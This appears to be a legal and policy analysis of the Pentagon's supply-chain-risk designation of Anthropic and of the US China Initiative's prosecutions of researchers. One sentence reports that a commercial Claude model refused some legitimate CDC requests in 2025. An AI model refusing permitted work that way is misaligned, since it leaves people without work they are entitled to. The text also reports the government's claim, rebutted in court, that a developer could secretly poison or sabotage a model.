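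Hegseth's order could do more damage, because it reached Anthropic's private customers. Suppose a company sells the military $1 billion of equipment a year and pays Anthropic $2 million for a customer service chatbot. It would drop the chatbot at once, even if it thought the order was illegal. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

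Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. Before the dispute, it had expected only several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue from the public sector, according to the California court's March ruling. Most of the predicted loss must therefore have been revenue from private companies.

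The government did not dispute these figures in court, but they are the company's own forecast, and nobody could test them because a judge suspended the measures after 27 days. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but the judge gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The growth is still some evidence about the designation's effect, since the designation stayed in force under the second law throughout and exclusion from military systems alone did not stop Anthropic from growing.

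### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of a 2010 concern about attacks on military computer systems. A company can challenge its use in an ordinary federal trial court. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

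Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The California case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the Washington case concerned only the designation under the 2018 Act.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March, finding that they were probably unlawful. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but the government won on the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and on some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. Her rulings left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

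In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, so Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). On 25 September, the court rejected both petitions, 2–1.

### Did Anthropic's speech cause its exclusion?

To prove First Amendment retaliation, a company has to show three things:

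- it engaged in protected speech
- the government took a materially adverse action against it, meaning one serious enough to matter
- the speech caused the action

Both courts thought Anthropic had shown the first two. The government argued in California that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had been publicly debating the proper limits on military AI, a matter of great public concern.

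The courts disagreed about what caused the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion quoted by Reason, relied on the timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas read Hegseth's angry post of 27 February, which denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", as mainly about that refusal, and wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual."

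Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years and recorded no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

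The punishment followed Anthropic's statement of 26 February, which both rejected the term and criticised the government, so the timing can't settle the question. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, because it offered Anthropic a way to avoid punishment just by signing. Lin thought signing would not have saved the company, since the Pentagon later told the court that it feared tampering regardless of what the contract said. That is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum. But Michael's memo supports Lin, because it cited the press, which an official who cared only about the contract would have had no reason to do.

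The refusal and the criticism probably both mattered, and if so, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the test Lin applied, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same action without that speech. Katsas instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the action.

The breadth of the measures is also evidence of motive. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why a defence contractor couldn't use it to answer customers' emails. Katsas's account is therefore plausible for the designation but much weaker for the other two measures, on which his court did not have to rule.

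Lin also considered a more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or customer. The test weighs the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its operations. She held that it did not apply because the government had gone well beyond managing its own contracts, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

### A hearing might have corrected the main error

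Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond before labeling it a danger and barring it from public contracts. Anthropic first saw the factual case against it after suing.

This mattered because the Pentagon's main fear was mistaken, and a meeting between engineers could have cleared it up in an afternoon. Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before using it. The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

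Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, in a case where the government had labelled Hesai a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that the government had to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond in writing before applying the label, unless there was a particular reason for urgency.

A month later the same court upheld the immediate exclusion of Anthropic on urgent national security grounds, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Anthropic had objected that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggests that the Pentagon could have waited two weeks for a hearing. The government can partly answer that removing software from military systems takes time even when the danger is real, but that explains the slow removal better than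 the lack of notice.

### Does a supply chain risk need a saboteur?

The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this to mean covert acts such as hiding malicious code, which is nearly the opposite of a supplier openly stating what it will not allow.

She also found procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth said only that none were available. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. It was dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors.

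The 2018 Act instead covers the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that this, too, required bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains why the majority disagreed. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that can limit how the military uses a product can "deny" a use, even if it does so openly and politely.

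Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the Act at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She did not decide the First Amendment question.

The wording partly supports the majority, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But words usually take some of their meaning from the words around them, which here include "sabotage". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply chain security, because refusing to sell on the buyer's terms is an ordinary commercial disagreement,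 which the government can end by buying elsewhere.

Because the two laws differ, each court could be right about its own statute, but the courts' explanations of why Hegseth made the designation contradict each other.

### How far judges should defer

Courts' usual deference on security questions helped the government in April. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, and thought the balance favoured the government, MeriTalk reports.

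At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But nobody can fully predict what any company's models will do, including those the Pentagon continued to buy. The government's lawyer therefore stressed trust, saying there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

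That worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic fixed the problem and nothing suggested bad intent. A military that depends on a model has reason to care how the developer's values might shape the next version.

Lin accepted that officials deserve deference, but found no concrete reason to suspect sabotage. She also thought the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fear. It had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and then discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. The threat is less contradictory than she suggests, because a military can need a product and still worry about depending on it. Seeking more software from Anthropic is much harder to explain if officials believed the company might sabotage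 it.

Deference makes most sense for questions that officers understand better than judges do, such as how reliable a model must be in combat. Judges are better placed to decide why an official acted, and they routinely do so by comparing the stated reasons with the documents. The danger of deferring on motive came up in the California case, when Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

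### Choosing a supplier or punishing one

Everyone in the litigation agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues for going further in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service.

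That is a strong argument for refusing to sign Anthropic's contract but a poor one for the label, because a buyer who finds a company's product too limited can go elsewhere. Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day he cut Anthropic off.

The Pentagon's best reason for doing more than cancelling Anthropic's contract was that Claude might still reach its systems through subcontractors. It could have told contractors not to use Claude in those systems, which would have protected the military without affecting the contractors' other business. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, and normally give a company notice and a hearing before excluding it. The Pentagon never explained why those rules were inadequate.

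A developer has little freedom to set its own terms if it can lose its other customers by refusing the government's. The public also loses information, because Anthropic's engineers know more than most people about where Claude fails, and 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

### What contractors expect, and what happens next

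Trade associations told the California court that the measures had already led to cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of their members faced rebuilding products that contained work done with Claude. The associations gave no total cost.

These predictions about the D.C. Circuit's ruling come from groups with an interest in the outcome. CCIA expects the ruling to create uncertainty for technology firms that want to work with the military and to weaken those firms' freedom to negotiate contracts. Anthropic warns that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

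Most contractors may notice little, since few would insist on limits that the Pentagon strongly opposes. The effect is likely to be greater on AI developers, which commonly restrict how customers may use their models. They now have a reason to drop such limits before negotiating for military work, or not to bid if they won't drop them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought then that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

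Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling, which would send the case to the Ninth Circuit. If that court agreed with Lin while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, two appeals courts would disagree about the motive for the same designation, and the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

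## The China Initiative: what security investigations cost in researchers

Between November 2018 and February 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted scientists under the China Initiative, a programme to stop people from stealing American technology for China. Anthropic could afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts at once, but a scientist who is arrested may lose a laboratory, a job and a grant long before a judge looks at the evidence.

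### From stolen secrets to undisclosed ties

The Department of Justice (2020) justified the programme by noting that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Officials also worried about the Thousand Talents Program, which China started in 2008 to recruit leading scientists and engineers from abroad. It had more than 7,000 participants by 2018. Many did legitimate research, but some passed on technology that belonged to their American employers.

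Prosecutors mostly charged academics with hiding ties to China rather than with theft. Leaving a Chinese appointment off a grant application could lead to a fraud charge, and denying the appointment to an investigator could lead to a charge of making false statements. Agencies need to know about applicants' other commitments to distribute grants fairly. But Kao and Tadepalli (2025) note in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* that these charges also let prosecutors bring cases without direct evidence that anyone had transferred technology.

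Many of the cases failed. Law360's *'Overheated'* counts nearly two dozen indicted academics and reports that more cases ended in dismissals than in convictions. In April 2021 the FBI's director told Congress that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government. By that September, the Initiative had produced 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). These figures aren't directly comparable, because the FBI's total wasn't limited to universities and investigations can take years.

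Thomas (2022), in *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*, describes the status in January 2022 of five of the best-known cases, none of which involved a charge of stealing secrets.

| Researcher | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hid ties to China from the Department of Energy | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hid a minor post at a Chinese university to get round limits on NASA funding | A judge acquitted him |
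| Qing Wang, Cleveland Clinic | Hid a Chinese affiliation from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about joining a Chinese talent programme and didn't report income from it | A jury convicted him |
| Simon Ang, University of Arkansas | Committed fraud and lied to investigators about Chinese patents | He admitted the lie, and prosecutors dropped the fraud charges |

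### The case against Gang Chen

On 14 January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a nanoengineer and former head of MIT's mechanical engineering department. Prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese activities off a 2017 grant application to the Department of Energy. MIT supported him, but his laboratory closed and his postdoctoral researchers moved to other groups.

The Department of Energy later told prosecutors that Chen had not been required to disclose those activities, and that they would not have affected its decision to fund him. Prosecutors could have asked about both points before arresting him. They had offered Chen a deal without a guilty plea, but he refused it because he feared it would not clear his name. A judge dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022.

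Chen said afterwards that he wasn't eager to apply for federal money again. He also moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics, according to *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The China Initiative, which was meant to protect American technology, had therefore helped to push a leading engineer out of one of the fields where the United States most wants to stay ahead.

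### The harm the government wanted to prevent

Economic espionage does happen, and it can badly damage a company. Janice Capener ran operations at a Chinese plant owned by Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker. She gave Orbit's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut the company.

Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American firms, and China benefited in 80 percent of them. Within five years of an incident, the victims' revenue and research spending had both fallen by roughly 40 percent.

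To check whether spies had chosen firms that were about to decline anyway, the researchers looked at attempted thefts that failed. At Valspar, a paint company, a technical director downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. Firms where the theft failed suffered no similar losses, which is good evidence that the successful thefts caused the losses at other firms.

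The study's larger claim is harder to believe. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over ten years, but Chinese exports did not rise overall. If theft caused the whole decline, one would expect the recipients of the stolen information to have gained more. Some of these industries may have been declining for other reasons.

These were thefts from companies, so they aren't evidence of how much harm a professor's undisclosed appointment does. Tromblay (2025) argues in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* that insiders do more damage than hackers, and that China uses talent programmes to recruit them. That is a good reason to make scientists disclose talent-programme contracts, but it doesn't show that criminal charges over incomplete forms prevent theft. Nobody seems to have measured how many thefts the Initiative prevented.

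### Departures and fear

The best-known study of the Initiative's effect on researchers used publication records to track scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later published only from other countries. It counted 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Yearly departures rose from 900 to 2,621, and the centre reports a 75 percent increase after the Initiative began. By 2021, two-thirds of those leaving were going to China.

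The increase began long before 2018, though. An earlier version of the study, Xie, Lin and colleagues' *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), lists the departures to mainland China for each year:

| Year | Engineering and computer science | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85 | 490 |
| 2015 | 110 | 715 |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 |

Departures to China grew by 49 percent in the three years before 2018 and by 40 percent in the three years after. China was spending heavily on science throughout this period and offering returning scientists money and prestige. The Initiative may well have persuaded some people to leave, but these numbers can't show how many. The study has no comparison group, such as Indian scientists in the United States, and it doesn't adjust for any growth in the number of Chinese scientists who could leave.

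Xie and his co-authors also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of this last group said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, which is roughly what happened to Chen.

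The survey probably exaggerates how common these fears were. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest, sent out the questionnaire through its members and professional associations, so worried people were more likely to see it and reply. The researchers warn of bias in this direction. The Initiative also wasn't the only cause of fear, since almost as many respondents blamed anti-Asian violence for feeling unsafe (65 percent) as blamed government investigations (67 percent). Thinking about leaving doesn't mean someone will leave, and 89 percent of respondents still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

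### Publications, citations and grants

In 2018 the NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists who might have hidden foreign support. By July 2021 its inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists, and 90 percent of the cases involved China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied how these inquiries affected other researchers. It compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

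After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 percent fewer papers than would be expected from the comparison group. They had been publishing about six papers a year, so each lost roughly one paper every eight years. Citations to their work fell by about 10 percent, which is more serious if it means the research got worse.

The decline in citations may not mean that these scientists' work got worse. Jia and colleagues point out that other scientists may have become less willing to cite them. Fewer citations from China could also explain part of the decline. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China began citing American research less after 2016, compared with British research. American scientists with Chinese collaborators probably had more readers in China to lose.

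The timing and pattern suggest that political pressure was at least part of the cause. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inquiries, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. It was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on collaboration with China. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, so the main effect was probably a general reluctance to work with China rather than disruption to particular laboratories. In interviews, scientists described giving up projects because an error in their paperwork might bring intense scrutiny. But the NIH inquiries and the China Initiative began in the same year, so the study can't separate their effects.

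Federal funding fell more than publishing did. Li and co-authors matched 6,926 American scientists who had regularly published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. From 2019, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second.

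The study measured the grants that scientists received, so it can't show whether agencies rejected more applications or scientists submitted fewer. The survey suggests that fear of applying was part of the reason. Scientists who changed topics generally lost less money than those who didn't, but in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, they lost more.

### Students who never came

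Flynn and his co-authors used 129,223 online CVs to study where science and engineering students went for their doctorates. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose the United States, relative to other students, a fall of about 15 percent from the average rate. Those who graduated from an American university became 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the country.

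Most of the missing students seem to have left China anyway. They became more likely to enrol in other English-speaking countries, and the researchers found no increase in enrolment at Chinese universities. Better opportunities in China therefore don't explain this loss well, although they may explain many of the departures that Xie's team counted.

The decline was largest among students from top universities. The researchers estimate that 5,760 fewer Chinese students started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 because of the tensions. Xie counted about 4,000 scientists who left the United States for China over the same four years, including those who would have left anyway. The United States may therefore have lost more students than scientists to the tensions, although the CVs came from people who chose to post them online and may not be typical.

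The China Initiative can't have started this decline, because enrolment began to fall two years before the program existed. Ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China also became less likely to choose the United States. Earlier research found no increase in student visa refusals. Flynn and his co-authors think the main cause was a perception of hostility that began with the 2016 presidential campaign. The study also found that ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States published about 8 percent less after 2016 than similar colleagues, whether or not they had ties to China.

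The studies all find that something discouraged Chinese scientists from coming to the United States and made those working there less productive than before. None separates the Justice Department's effect from the effects of the NIH, the trade war, political speeches or street violence. Ending one programme would therefore probably not reverse the losses.

### AI researchers and visas

American AI research draws on the same supply of students. Students from China earned about 17 percent of the science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded in 2020, and in the decade before 2015 about 87 percent of Chinese graduates planned to stay in the United States. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at UCLA and now leads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is one of the best-known AI researchers to have returned to China.

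So far, few established AI researchers have followed him. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, looked at 100 top AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still there, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three had gone to other countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). About 2 percent left each year, and some would have moved without any political pressure. Silicon Valley companies often pay two or three times as much as China's large technology companies, which probably helps to keep people.

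The Carnegie figures are reassuring about researchers who were already famous in 2019, but they don't cover students who have since gone to London or Toronto instead. The 10 researchers who left for China were also very influential. Even a small number of departures could matter, because one researcher who knows which experiments are worth running can save a laboratory a great deal of computing time.

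The trend may also have changed since 2025. Times Higher Education reports that more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists in various fields left American posts for China in the first eight months of 2026. Academics it interviewed attributed the departures to uncertain funding, the second Trump administration's scrutiny of China, and China's larger research budgets.

Visa rules also affect the supply of researchers. In 2018, the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in some sensitive fields. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, when the worker was outside the country. The fee was initially set to last 12 months. A federal judge in Washington upheld it that December, and the US Chamber of Commerce appealed.

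The fee is the same for each worker, regardless of salary. It exceeds the first year's salary of a postdoctoral researcher whom a university hires from abroad at $70,000 a year, but adds only 10 percent to that of a worker whom an AI company hires at $1 million. The fee did not apply to most foreign students who switched to an H-1B without leaving the United States, so it discouraged employers from recruiting abroad more than it drove out recent graduates.

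### Ancestry, due process and academic freedom

Critics of the Initiative argued that the government chose whom to investigate partly by ancestry. By one count, 88 percent of the people charged with grant fraud under the programme were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because China's talent programmes recruited many scientists of Chinese origin and investigators were looking for ties to China.

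Conviction rates are better evidence. *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* (Guo, 2021) describes a study by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group. The study found that prosecutors brought Economic Espionage Act charges disproportionately against people of Chinese heritage, but won convictions against them much less often than against other defendants. This could be because prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence, or because theft for a foreign country is harder to prove than theft for a domestic rival.

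Prosecutors brought similar cases before the Initiative began. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two civil-liberties lawyers, describe the case of Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist. Prosecutors looked for evidence of espionage, found none and charged her with lesser offences, which they dropped five months later. In 2015 prosecutors also dropped charges that Xiaoxing Xi, a professor, had shared technology with China. The lawyers' organisation represents Xi.

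The Constitution forbids the government from choosing defendants by race, but defendants can rarely prove that this happened. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant has to show that the government could have prosecuted similar people of another race and didn't. A scientist would need to know which colleagues had left the same information off their forms and were not charged, and usually only the government knows that.

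Due process was weakest outside the criminal courts. Chen and Hu at least had judges who could end their cases. The NIH reported that nearly 100 researchers had resigned or lost their jobs because of its inquiries, far more than the Initiative convicted. Randy Katz, then Berkeley's head of research, told Congress that agencies were seeking to punish researchers without adequate due process. He believed one researcher was innocent, but that researcher agreed not to apply for grants for a while to avoid displeasing an agency that could make or ruin a career. Anthropic had a similar reason to negotiate over the June export order instead of suing.

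The pressure also reached people nobody had accused. In a survey by the American Physical Society, nearly 20 percent of respondents had withdrawn from international collaborations because of research-security policies, most of them at least partly by choice. Some physicists had stopped writing recommendation letters for students applying for jobs in China, although such letters reveal no secrets and withholding them makes nobody safer.

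### What narrower rules would do

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said genuine security concerns had motivated the cases, but he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias and that a loss of trust could damage national security. People who fear the FBI are less likely to tell it when a foreign government threatens them.

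Olsen also said that in cases against academics, his division would look at the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material (important enough to affect a decision) and whether the case was connected to national or economic security. It would then consider whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. If a researcher had voluntarily corrected a form and settled the matter with the agency, that would count against prosecution.

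These tests would probably have stopped the case against Gang Chen, because the Department of Energy would have funded him anyway. Lieber's case is harder to classify, because his lies to investigators showed intent but nobody showed that he had harmed American security. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) cites a security analyst who wanted the government to separate cases like his from espionage. A funding agency could then cut off a dishonest applicant's grants without anyone suggesting that the applicant was a spy.

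Clear disclosure forms would help both scientists and investigators. Scientists can't reliably obey disclosure rules that differ between agencies, and investigators waste time on honest mistakes. The inspector general of the National Science Foundation said that her 20-person office could hardly keep up with the allegations even if she doubled her investigative staff. In January 2022 the White House told agencies to standardise their disclosure forms and let researchers correct earlier omissions. Later that year, Congress barred members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from receiving federal research money, so scientists at least know which contracts they must refuse.

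A narrower approach would still miss some threats. Someone who plans to steal a secret may fill in every form correctly, and a prosecutor who has to prove intent will sometimes let a guilty person go. Restricting who can copy the data probably protects the most valuable research better than checking everyone's affiliations. An AI laboratory, for example, could let a visiting researcher run experiments on a model without letting them download its weights.

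The Justice Department continued to prosecute espionage after 2022 but dropped some of the technical disclosure cases, according to Dechert's *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death"*. Olsen's tests are department policy, not law, so a later administration can abandon them without Congress. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a programme similar to the China Initiative, but the bill expired without a Senate vote.
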